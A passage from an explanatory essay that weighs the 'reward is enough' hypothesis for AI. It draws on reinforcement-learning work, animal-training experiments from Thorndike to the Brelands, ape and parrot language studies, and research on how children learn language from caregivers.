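Doina Precup, one of the four people behind the hypothesis, has since suggested in lecture slides that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better way to put it. This wording includes the environment, as Roitblat said the claim should. The slides are based on the paper by Silver and colleagues, which she calls a thought experiment. She also writes that the natural world is rich enough for reward to be enough, but that most environments in reinforcement learning research definitely are not. If she is right, most experiments in the field can't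 provide much evidence for or against the hypothesis.

In 2025, Silver and Sutton built on the idea by predicting that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience", a phrase that leaves room for some human data at the start. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports that they expect this because progress from human data alone is slowing. The 2021 paper had already argued that a learner can't get everything from recorded behaviour, because even a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts would hardly teach anyone to build a nut harvester. Both points support adding experience to human data rather than replacing it.

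According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton gave a talk in Singapore in which he showed a video of a baby crawling around and examining its toys, and said that people can generate new knowledge through experience while language models can't. This contrast applies better to a model that has only learned to predict text than to one that has also practised maths or programming by trial and error. The example also doesn't clearly support the claim that reward is enough, because the article doesn't mention anyone rewarding the baby. Its curiosity must come from inborn rewards, from learning by prediction or from both.

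### Reasoning before language

In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose reversing the usual order of training, so that a language model first learns to reason from rewards and learns human language afterwards. They suspect that models trained to predict text learn shortcuts instead of methods. To test this, they asked six models to write very simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and some worked examples in the prompt. The average scores were about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained extensively with rewards to reason, did much better than the rest in the first language. It scored 95% at copying a string of five characters, but only 1% at sorting five elements. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about newer systems.

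Han and colleagues' main experiment used Go on a small nine-by-nine board. An agent that learned only from rewards won every game against one that had only imitated the top 100 players. It also beat agents that had imitated first and then trained on rewards, with a penalty for straying from the imitated style of play. It won 66% of games against one such agent and 92% against another with a stricter penalty. Han and colleagues say that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could end up playing equally well. So the experiment shows the harm done by the penalty at least as clearly as any harm from human examples. Han and colleagues reply that language models need a similar penalty, because without one the models drift into gibberish that still earns reward.

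They agree that training from scratch on rewards is infeasible in ordinary language, which has too many tokens to choose from. They suggest starting with logic games that use only a few symbols, gradually making the games harder, and then transferring the middle layers of the network to a language model. They leave open which games to use and whether the skill would transfer. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. In its controlled experiments, reward training helped models in unfamiliar contexts only if they had already had a little exposure to those contexts in pretraining.

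Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to skip pretraining. *Era of Experience* (2026) relayed reports in March that the company's first funding round would be the largest ever for a European startup. The funding shows that investors find the argument persuasive, but not that it is correct. If the company produced an agent that learned to talk and reason with no human text to imitate, that would support the hypothesis far better than any thought experiment about pebbles. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Silver could still argue, consistent with the 2021 paper, that the environment was not rich enough.

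## Experiments on training animals

In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike began shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. In some boxes, a cat could open the door by pulling a loop of string. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it caught the loop by accident. One cat took 160 seconds to get out on its first attempt and about 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth. Thorndike saw no moment when the cats suddenly understood how to open the door. He concluded that actions followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation, and actions followed by discomfort less likely. He called this the *law of effect*.

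Thorndike also tried to teach cats by letting them watch another cat escape and by moving their paws through the right action. Neither seemed to help, so he thought a cat had to perform the action on its own and be rewarded for it.

### Training a chicken to sell toys

Thorndike waited for the right action to happen by chance. B. F. Skinner found a faster method, called shaping. In 1943 he and two colleagues wanted a pigeon to bowl a wooden ball with a swipe of its beak. They waited to reward the first swipe, but the pigeon didn't make one. They then rewarded it just for looking at the ball, and later for movements more and more like a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball against the walls of its box.

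One of those colleagues, Keller Breland, started a business with his wife Marian, training animals for zoos, shop displays and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), the Brelands report training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer and whales.

In one of the Brelands' displays, a chicken delivered toys. When a light came on, the chicken pulled a rubber loop, which released a plastic capsule onto a 16-inch slide. The chicken then pecked the capsule off the end of the slide to the customer, and an automatic feeder gave the chicken food. The Brelands taught the last step first. They placed a capsule on the slide by hand and rewarded the chicken for knocking it off. Once it did this reliably, they taught it to pull the loop when the light came on. By then a capsule meant food, so value could spread back from the capsule to the loop. The light also became a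 sign, but only of when to pull the loop.

Most of the chickens learned the routine quickly. The trainers supplied the order of the steps, and reward did the rest.

### Animals that drift away from their training

When the capsules began to roll, chickens that had neatly pecked stationary ones started grabbing the capsules, dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor. This never earned them any food, but some chickens did it with more than half of their capsules. About a fifth of the chickens never learned the task.

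The Brelands had similar trouble with a raccoon they were training to put coins in a metal box. It easily learned to pick up one coin but was reluctant to let go of it. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time even though it brought no reward.

Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They worked quickly at first, but after some weeks or months they began dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and would not get enough to eat in a day. Hunger usually makes an animal work harder, but it made the pigs' problem worse.

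Breland and Breland used rewards to train pigs, chickens and a raccoon, but the animals drifted from the rewarded behavior towards what their species do with food. They called this *instinctive drift*. Pigs root for food, chickens pound seed pods and insects, and a raccoon may rub a crayfish to remove its shell.

These are case reports without control groups, and the Brelands picked them from a larger number of failures. But laziness can't explain them, since the new behaviour took more effort and delayed the food. A later explanation is that the same rewards that trained the animals to carry the coin also led them to associate it with food, so they began to treat it like food. William Timberlake and his colleagues found support for this in rats, which seized and gnawed a rolling ball bearing when it signalled food, even though they would have got the food without touching it.

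Some of Skinner's followers thought the Brelands were abandoning their field. In CattleDog Publishing's interview *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, she recalled that Skinner thought so too at first, but that they made up. The paper rejected three assumptions behind the theory, not training by reward itself. The assumptions were that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn to connect any response with any stimulus about equally well.

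### Which punishment goes with which cue

John Garcia tested something close to the third assumption. While studying low doses of radiation, he noticed that rats drank less from the plastic water bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass ones in their home cages. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste that the rats connected with feeling ill.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks to their feet, then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

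This reversal rules out two simple explanations. If rats noticed tastes more easily, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too. If illness were a stronger punishment, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets, using their size and taste as the two cues, and got the same pattern. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the original paper.

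The critics' one good objection was that the study had no control groups. A rat that has just been shocked may be nervous about any new light, and a nauseous rat may be wary of any new taste, without having connected the light with the shock or the taste with the nausea. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) reports that he and Van Miller found that both reactions exist but wear off within hours.

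They then designed an experiment whose results these reactions could not explain. Each rat licked a spout once, and got either a flash of light or a sweet taste. Some rats then received a drug that made them ill and others a shock. The next day each rat got the drug or shock it had missed, so all of them had experienced both. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before a shock or a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations. Five experiments with this kind of control gave the same result.

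Rats can learn to avoid a taste that comes before a shock, but Domjan notes that this takes very different conditions. They can also connect a taste with illness that starts hours later, which researchers have not found with other kinds of cue.

A rat that feels ill has recently seen, heard, smelled and tasted many things, and the illness doesn't indicate which of them caused it. Rats are biased towards blaming what they ate, so one bad meal can be enough to teach them the connection. This bias makes the punishment far more informative than it would be to a learner that considered every possible cause. But a trainer who wants a rat to connect illness with a light has to work against this inborn bias.

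### Learning a maze without food

The law of effect also implies that an animal won't learn without a reward. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with three groups of rats in a difficult maze. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. The third found food only from the eleventh day on.

The third group made far fewer errors on day 12, as a graph in a Macmillan textbook shows. If learning required food, these rats would have only just started learning on day 11. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that they went on to do better than the rats that had found food from the start. Tolman called what they had learned in the first ten days *latent learning*, because it didn't show in their behaviour until they had a use for it. He thought reward mostly affects whether an animal uses what it knows.

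The simple update rule for values can't easily explain such a quick improvement, because a turn ten moves from the food would still have no value until the tenth rewarded trip. Faster versions can credit the whole route after one success, but they would also credit any wrong turns the rat had just made. A rat that already knew the maze's layout could work out the better route once it knew where the food was.

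The rats may have had some reward other than food during those ten days. Even the group that never found food improved a little, perhaps because rats like exploring or dislike dead ends. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Jensen concluded from three studies that neither reward nor a mental map could easily explain all of his results. One of the studies suggested that rats tire of blind alleys and avoid them, though its design was not clear. Some of the improvement may therefore not depend on a map. But latent learning also appears in experiments that carefully remove hidden rewards, so it is probably real.

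Tolman had other evidence for maps. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats to take a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered them 18 other paths. Few rats took the paths next to the blocked one. They most often chose a path that led roughly straight to where the food had been. But a lamp stood near the food, so some of the rats may just have run towards the light.

Psychologists often treat Tolman's maze experiments as the start of a break with behaviourism, although Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was continuing a debate among behaviourists. The results are evidence against the view that animals learn only what they are rewarded for, but not against the view of Silver and colleagues, who allow that a reward-maximiser can also learn by prediction.

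### Washoe and Nim

Researchers who wanted to teach animals language soon found that food rewards were little help in teaching speech. Breland and Breland mention that many species are very hard to train to make sounds for food. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home around 1950, and after years of work she could badly pronounce about four words.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner thought the problem might be the chimpanzee's voice, so in 1966 they began teaching American Sign Language to Washoe, a chimpanzee less than a year old. She lived in a trailer in their garden in Nevada, and people signed to her all day during meals, games and outings. The Gardners tried rewarding her, often with tickling, for gestures that looked a bit like signs, but they and their students also demonstrated signs and moulded her hands into the right shape. They counted a sign as learned only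 after three observers had seen her use it appropriately without prompting and she had then used it on fifteen days in a row. After a little over four years she had learned 132 signs.

Washoe's training combined reward, instruction and constant company, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Her adopted son Loulis provides better evidence about the role of reward. For his first five years with her, people used only seven signs around him. He still learned about fifty, mostly from Washoe and other chimpanzees. No human trainer rewarded him for learning those signs, although other chimpanzees' reactions may have rewarded him.

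It is unclear whether Washoe's signing was language. She became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University who had studied under Skinner, hoped to settle such questions with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned 125 signs in under four years, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs.

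Terrace at first thought that Nim's combinations of signs followed rules, partly because Nim tended to put "more" before other signs. He changed his mind when he watched the videotapes. Roughly four in ten of Nim's utterances repeated signs that his teacher had just made, and only about one in ten was spontaneous. Nim also often interrupted his teachers. Children's sentences get longer and more complicated with age, but Nim's stayed at between one and two signs on average. His longest utterance had sixteen signs, mostly repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace and his colleagues concluded that Nim had learned to make signs that got him what he wanted. They saw similar prompting by teachers in films of Washoe.

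The Gardners and their colleagues blamed the way Nim was taught. He had around sixty teachers, who gave him many of his lessons in a small, bare room, drilling him with rewards. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager later found that he interrupted less and signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation than in drills. This supports the Gardners' view that the teaching affected how he used signs, but it doesn't show that he had any grammar.

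A more general worry is that animals may be responding to unintended cues from people. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number. His owner had rewarded correct answers with carrots and bread, and Hans had found an easier way to get the food than learning arithmetic. The Gardners guarded against cueing by showing Washoe pictures that the person reading her signs could not see. She still named most of them correctly, which is good evidence that she knew individual signs, but the test did not measure whether she could use sentences.

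### Kanzi and Alex

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh accidentally discovered the clearest case of an animal learning without being taught. In the early 1980s, she was trying to teach a bonobo called Matata to use *lexigrams*, abstract symbols on a keyboard that stand for words. Matata made little progress in two years. Her adopted son Kanzi was usually nearby, climbing on her or getting in the way. When Matata left to breed, Kanzi, then two and a half, started using the keyboard, more than a hundred times on the first day. Like Tolman's rats, he had learned something without showing it until then.

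Pressing the symbol for a food or a game often got Kanzi that food or game, so he did receive some reward for using symbols. But no trainer had built up his use of symbols step by step, and Matata, the bonobo who did get that training, learned far less. She was an adult when her lessons began, so the difference could be due to age instead of method.

Kanzi also learned to understand spoken English. In 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues published a test comparing him at the age of eight with a two-year-old girl called Alia. They gave each of them 660 spoken requests, many deliberately odd, such as requests to put an object somewhere it would not normally go. In the main part of the test, the speaker was hidden behind a one-way mirror, and the people in the room wore headphones so they couldn't give the answer away. Kanzi carried out 72% of the requests correctly and Alia 66%.

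Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers*, puts Kanzi's overall performance at about the level of a human toddler. But the linguist Robert Truswell reanalyzed the results and found that when a request named two objects joined by "and", Kanzi got 22% right and Alia 68%. Kanzi often brought only one of the two objects. He may have understood many sentences by combining the important words in the most sensible way, with little idea of how the words were grouped. His own messages on the keyboard were short and nearly all requests.

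Irene Pepperberg taught Alex, an African grey parrot she bought in 1977, mainly by having him watch people. Earlier psychologists had tried to teach birds to talk by rewarding them with food and had little success. In Pepperberg's method, Alex watched two people. One held up an object and asked what it was. The other named it and got the object, or made a mistake and got a scolding. The two then swapped roles, and Alex could join in. When he named an object, such as a cork, his reward was the object itself.

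Alex, a grey parrot, learned to name about fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes. When Pepperberg showed him two objects and asked what was the same or different about them, he answered correctly with "colour", "shape" or "matter" (material) about 80% of the time, including for objects he had not seen before. His trainers could have cued him, though it is harder to cue a spoken word than a number of taps, and Pepperberg often used testers who had not taught him the topic. She also tried teaching other grey parrots with only video and audio recordings, and they didn't learn to use the words. Those experiments are better evidence about the training method than Alex's success, because she changed the amount of social contact and kept the species the same, but they involved only a few birds.

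### Dogs and pointing

Dogs can follow human pointing without any of this training. In the standard test, a person hides food under one of two containers and points to the right one. According to Kumar, dogs reliably choose that container, while chimpanzees often do no better than chance without extensive training. Puppies also do better than wolf pups of a similar age. He concludes that domestication gave dogs a bias towards following human signals.

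Pet dogs may follow pointing because they have learned that a human hand often leads to food. Monique Udell and her colleagues reported in 2008 that wolves raised by people followed pointing well and that dogs in a shelter often did not, which suggests that experience matters a lot. Studies of very young puppies suggest otherwise. In 2021, Emily Bray and her colleagues found that 375 puppies, tested at about eight weeks old, followed pointing from the first trial and didn't get much better with practice. Genes accounted for roughly 40% of the differences in how well the puppies did. Another study from that year found that dog puppies did better than wolf pups, although the wolf pups had spent far more time with people.

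It is also unclear how strong the ability is. ManyDogs, a group of laboratories that ran the same test in 20 places, reported in 2023 that 455 dogs chose the right container only slightly more often than chance. The comparison with chimpanzees may be unfair too. Many of those chimpanzees grew up in institutions and took the test through bars, and apes that grow up with people do better. Dogs probably have an inborn advantage that experience strengthens. Even so, following a finger to food is much simpler than following an instruction such as "wait for the green man".

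### The animal or the method?

Neither reward nor any other method has taught an animal anything like human language. An ape's brain might be unable to learn a language however it was taught. If so, the ape experiments provide little evidence about what reward could teach a different learner. Ho and colleagues also point out that most animals rarely reward or punish each other to teach, so they have little experience of rewards used to communicate.

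One way to separate the two explanations is to give an ape and a child the same upbringing. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son Donald for nine months. By the end, Gua responded correctly to 95 spoken phrases and Donald to 107. Gua never said a word, whereas Donald began to copy the barks she made when she saw food. This was only one pair, but it suggests that much of the difference comes from the learner rather than the teaching. Apes and children also differ in how they copy other people, which supports this interpretation.

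The comparison with Gua doesn't show that Donald could have learned to speak from rewards alone, because his parents talked to both of them and showed them things all day. Testing what rewards and punishments alone can teach a human would require raising a child without words, gestures or examples, which would be unethical.

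## How children learn from others, and what happens when they cannot

Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can study what parents reward, and they can study the few children whom nobody could talk to. Skinner thought the evidence about parents would support him. In 1957, after working on language for two decades, he proposed that children learn to speak by much the same process he had used to teach his pigeon to bowl.

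### Skinner's account of language and Chomsky's review

In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's 2024 extended edition of *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner describes parents shaping a child's speech by first rewarding any sound that vaguely resembles a word. A thirsty toddler might get water for "wa" at first, and later only for "water".

Skinner thought that parents also teach words by rewarding a child for echoing them. A child who can echo may produce a new word straight away, which he called a "short-circuiting" of the gradual process in another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition. But the child must first learn to echo. Skinner wrote that a child trying to make the right sound is like someone looking for a hat, and produces as many different sounds as possible until the right one appears.

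Some experimental evidence supports this. Michael Goldstein and his colleagues (2003) asked mothers to smile at their eight-month-old babies and touch them immediately after they babbled. These babies' sounds became more like speech than those of babies whose mothers gave the same responses at unrelated times. So social rewards can affect early speech sounds, although sentences are much more complex than babbling.

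The linguist Noam Chomsky's main complaint in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) was that Skinner's central term, reinforcement, had lost its meaning outside the laboratory. When a rat presses a lever for food, anyone can identify the food as the reinforcer before the rat learns anything. But in Skinner's book, people talk to themselves because it is reinforcing, and a writer can be reinforced by readers who live centuries later. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean little more than "X wants Y" or "X likes Y". If so, the claim that children learn language through reinforcement can't be wrong, but it doesn't explain how they learn it.

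This resembles Roitblat's complaint that the "reward is enough" proposal is circular. If a child's curiosity and urge to copy people both count as inborn rewards, almost any way of learning fits the proposal.

Chomsky also pointed out that children pick up words from television and from other children. An immigrant's child may learn a new language perfectly in the street while the parents, who try much harder, keep missing its subtleties. Anyone who reads a newspaper understands sentences unlike any they have met before, so they can't have been rewarded for those particular sentences.

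Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist who defended Skinner in 1970, replied that Skinner's book was a hypothesis and that much of Chomsky's review attacked a different theory, in which rewards work by reducing needs such as hunger. This objection has some merit, and Chomsky noted that Skinner rejected that theory. But MacCorquodale's reply doesn't show how rewarding some sentences would teach a child to produce the right new ones.

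In his review, Chomsky accepted that reinforcement plays a significant role in language learning and suggested that the brain might be built to work out grammatical rules from the sentences a child hears. He said there was no evidence for any specific claim about how much of that learning comes from feedback and how much from what the child contributes. People often remember the review as having shown that grammar is inborn, but Chomsky claimed less than that.

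### What parents correct

To find out what parents approve of, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) searched recordings of three children, called Adam, Eve and Sarah, for replies such as "That's right" or "That's wrong", and compared the grammar of the sentences that came before. Approval depended on whether the child had said something true, and they found no sign that it depended on grammar. When Eve said "he a girl" about her mother, her mother said that was right. When Adam said, in correct grammar, that Walt Disney came on television on Tuesday, his mother said no, because it was on another day. Brown and Hanlon remarked that children trained this way nevertheless usually become adults who speak grammatically but are not especially truthful.

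Brown and Hanlon's finding is strong evidence against the idea that parents teach grammar with praise. It doesn't show that parents never correct grammar, though many later writers read it that way. Seedhouse (2010), in *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*, points out that Brown and Hanlon looked only for explicit words of approval and disapproval. He went back to two of the 110 hours of recordings of Adam. In one exchange Adam, aged three, asks "did he took his pencil sharpener?" His mother repeats the question with "take", and a few lines later Adam asks "did he take it?"

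One exchange can't show that Adam learned anything, since he may have known "take" already. But such rephrasing is common. In *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman studied 40 mothers and found that those with two-year-olds were more likely to repeat a child's sentence when it was ungrammatical. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. They found that adults rephrased mistakes significantly more often than they repeated correct sentences, whether the mistakes were in pronunciation, vocabulary or grammar. The children often repeated the corrected part, and sometimes objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

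If a child asks "did he took it?" and an adult says "no", the child will probably hear an answer to the question rather than a correction of the grammar. If the adult instead says "did he take it?", the child can find the mistake by comparing the two versions.

It is harder to show that children need this help. Matthew Saxton taught young children invented verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell", which becomes "pold". They were much more likely to learn "pold" if an adult said it just after they had said "pelled" than if the adult used it first. But *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) tracked two common errors over time and found that rephrasing was related to children's later grammar, though not in the way you would expect if it worked as a correction. In a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, Marisa Casillas and her colleagues found that adults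 spoke directly to young children for less than four minutes an hour. The children still began to talk at about the usual age, presumably because they overheard a lot.

Parents' reactions could also reward good grammar without anyone intending it. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, tested this on small language models so they could separate reactions that a real child always gets together. They trained the models to predict up to 10 million words of speech to children. They then used recordings to work out which kinds of sentence tend to get a given reaction from parents, and rewarded the models for producing such sentences.

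The table gives the change in the chance that a sentence was grammatical, in percentage points, compared with models that had no rewards.

| What the parent does | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence pattern ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Asks for clarification ("what?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Responds warmly ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
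| Stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

So parents' reactions do contain some information about grammar, but not in their praise. None of these rewards reliably improved the models' performance on standard tests of whether they prefer a correct sentence to an almost identical incorrect one. A reward the researchers designed to target grammatical errors did help, so the method itself can work.

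The drop in the last row may have come from rewarding mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents stay on topic when they rephrase a child's mistake, so a model rewarded whenever a parent's reply is on topic may be rewarded for making mistakes. The same reply would then help a child who listens to the words but mislead a learner that only registers whether the reply was on topic.

### Working out what someone means

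A correction is no use to a child who can't tell what the adult is talking about. The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks children work this out through *joint attention*, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know it. At around nine to twelve months, shortly before most of them start to talk, babies begin to follow other people's gaze, point at things and check whether the other person is looking.

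In one of his group's experiments, an adult told a toddler, "Let's find the toma." She took an unfamiliar object out of a bucket, frowned and put it back, then did the same with another. Finally she found one and smiled. Children of about eighteen months learned that this object was the toma, although it wasn't the first thing they had seen after hearing the word. The adult's smile showed that she had found what she was looking for; it did not reward anything the child had done. Only a child who understood that she was looking for something could learn from it.

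Tomasello goes further and argues that humans are unusual in forming *shared intentions*, or aims that two people pursue together and know they share. He and two colleagues had adults play simple games with toddlers and then suddenly stop. The toddlers often tried to get the adult to start again, even when they could have got the toy themselves. Young chimpanzees never did this, though the experiment included only three. Joint attention can't depend on sight alone, since blind children learn to talk.

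Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, thought that signs, such as words, are tools for controlling behaviour, which people first use on each other and then on themselves. A parent says "wait" at the kerb. Later the child says "wait" aloud when alone, and eventually only thinks it. The child can then use the word to interrupt an action that would otherwise happen automatically.

His colleague Alexei Leontiev tested this with a game in which players answered questions about the colours of things without naming two forbidden colours or using any colour twice. In some rounds they could use coloured cards as reminders, for example by turning over the forbidden ones. The cards hardly helped children of five or six. Those aged ten to thirteen made about three mistakes without the cards and almost none with them. Adults did fairly well either way, perhaps because they could keep track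 in their heads. Each age group had only seven or eight people, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

In a later experiment, Stephanie Carlson and her colleagues (2005) showed three-year-olds a large and a small pile of sweets and told them that they would get the pile they did *not* point to. Many kept pointing at the large pile, and so kept getting the small one. The children found it easier to make the choice that got them more when the sweets were out of sight and pictures stood for the piles, an elephant for the large one and a mouse for the small one.

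### Natural pedagogy, and copying too much

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think babies come prepared to be taught. In their theory of *natural pedagogy*, eye contact, a sing-song tone and the baby's name all signal that what follows is worth learning. Babies then expect to learn something general, such as what this kind of object is for, rather than something true only at that moment. If that is right, a baby needs far fewer examples, because it doesn't have to work out which of the many things adults do are meant to teach it.

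The evidence is mixed. Atsushi Senju and Csibra (2008) found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first looked at them or spoken in the tone people use with babies. Joanna Szufnarowska and her colleagues (2014) got the same effect when the adult just shivered, so anything that catches a baby's attention may have this effect. In another experiment, nine-month-olds seemed to remember what an object looked like if an adult pointed it out to them, but to remember where it was if the adult merely reached for it. Priya Silverstein and her colleagues tried twice to reproduce that result and failed. Babies clearly like eye contact and baby talk, and attend more when they get them, but it is less clear that these signals change what babies think they are learning.

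Older children do learn from demonstrations, but they sometimes copy too faithfully. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration began with some useless steps, including poking a stick into a hole in the top. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied everything. When it was transparent and they could see that the stick touched nothing, they mostly skipped the useless steps. Three- and four-year-old children copied those steps with both boxes.

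This copying can be useful, even though it looks foolish, because many skills contain steps whose purpose a beginner can't see, such as soaking a poisonous root before cooking it. A child who copies everything can learn these steps without being poisoned first. A learner that cared only about getting the reward quickly would do what the chimpanzees did. Kumar describes this excessive copying, or *overimitation*, as robust across cultures. That may be too strong, since Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found less of it among Aka forager children in central Africa than among the children of neighbouring farmers. Children may also copy because they think the adult wants them to, or to fit in.

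### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If human children are specially equipped to learn from others, they should outperform apes on social tasks before they do so on anything else. Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and their colleagues (2007) tested this by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden objects, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tasks involved following gaze, understanding pointing and copying a solution.

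| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann's group concluded that children start with special social skills, not just more of the intelligence apes have. These skills let children learn what the people around them know, and their lead over apes in other areas comes later.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair. A human tested every participant, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. The children also sat near a parent, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and most had lost their mothers. And a child of two and a half has already had more than two years of people talking and pointing, so the results can't show how much of the social advantage is inborn. They do show that the gap is not general, because a chimpanzee that can use a tool as well as a toddler does much worse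 at learning from a demonstration of how to use it.

### Learning a task from one instruction

Adults can often do a new task correctly on the first try after being told how, which psychologists call *rapid instructed task learning*. Michael Cole and his colleagues studied it by building 64 tasks out of twelve simple rules. For example, the instruction "same", "sweet", "left index" meant to press with the left index finger if the next two words both named sweet things or both named things that weren't sweet. People practised four of the tasks and could usually perform the other sixty straight away. Kumar notes that macaques often need many rewarded trials to learn even a simple link between a picture and a response.

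Part of the explanation is that the person already knows what "sweet" means and how to move a finger, and only has to learn from the instruction how to combine them. Brain scans suggest that areas at the front of the brain represent the instructed task before the person has tried it, then coordinate the areas that carry it out. This preparation can even interfere with other tasks. Nachshon Meiran's group gave people an instruction to use later and a different task to do first. The unused instruction slowed them down when it called for the opposite response to the one the first task required, as if it were already a habit.

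Instructions can also override rewards. In 2009, Bradley Doll and his colleagues had people learn by trial and error which of several symbols paid off most often, but first told them falsely that one of the poorer symbols was good. Many kept choosing it long after they had seen enough results to learn otherwise.

Kumar proposes that evolution biased humans towards using what other people say to guide their actions. He compares this to *instruction tuning*, the fine-tuning on example answers that enables a language model to follow new instructions. People who could pass on survival skills in words would have had an advantage, and natural selection could have favoured brains that quickly turned words into actions.

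The proposal fits what we know about overimitation and apes, but it comes from a position paper with no new experiments. Adults have also had decades of practice at following instructions, and their schooling is much like instruction tuning. Three-year-olds are much worse at it. If they have been sorting cards by colour and someone tells them to sort by shape, they can often repeat the new rule correctly but go on sorting by colour. A lot of the ability therefore develops later, whatever humans inherit. Kumar suggests testing toddlers on new tasks and tracking whether they improve in step with their language, which would help to separate what is inherited from what develops later.

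### Children who grew up without conversation

These findings show that children learn from other people in ways that go beyond reward, but they don't show what would happen if children couldn't learn from others. The evidence on that comes from children who were treated cruelly, neglected or deaf. The causes of their difficulties are hard to separate, because a child without language has usually lacked other things too.

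| | Language around the child | Care and company | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie, found at 13 | Almost none | Almost none, and beatings | Poor |
| Isabelle, found at 6 | Gestures from her mother | Her mother | Poor |
| Children in Romanian institutions | Speech, but little of it addressed to them | Little, from changing staff | Varied |
| Deaf children of hearing parents who don't sign | None they can perceive well | Usually normal | Usually normal |

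Genie's father kept her tied up in a bedroom near Los Angeles from the age of about twenty months until 1970. He beat her for making noise and growled at her instead of speaking. When social workers found her, she could say almost nothing. She learned hundreds of words within a few years, but she still said things like "Applesauce buy store". The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her, found that she was very good at some visual puzzles.

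Genie's case is poor evidence for the specific claim that grammar must be learned in childhood, though people often cite it as proof. Years of punishment had taught her to be silent, she was malnourished, and doctors never settled whether she had been disabled from birth.

Isabelle, an American girl found in 1938, recovered more fully than Genie. Her family had hidden her in a dark room with her mother, who could neither hear nor speak. She had rickets from her diet and the lack of sunlight, and she made only croaking sounds. Within about two years of teaching, she had caught up with other children her age. A child can therefore still learn a language after six years of malnutrition and no speech. Isabelle may have done better because she had her mother's company, or because she was seven years younger than Genie when help came.

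The evidence from Romania is much better, because researchers there could compare groups. When the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues selected 136 of them, aged between six and 31 months, and randomly assigned half to foster families. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers had to create it. They let any child in the other half leave if a family became available.

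At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81 and those left in institutions averaged 73, while Bucharest children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109. Because placement was random, the eight-point difference must be due to fostering and not to families picking the brightest babies. Timing mattered a great deal for language. Children who moved before about fifteen months spoke normally for their age by three and a half, while those who moved after two years did no better than those who stayed.

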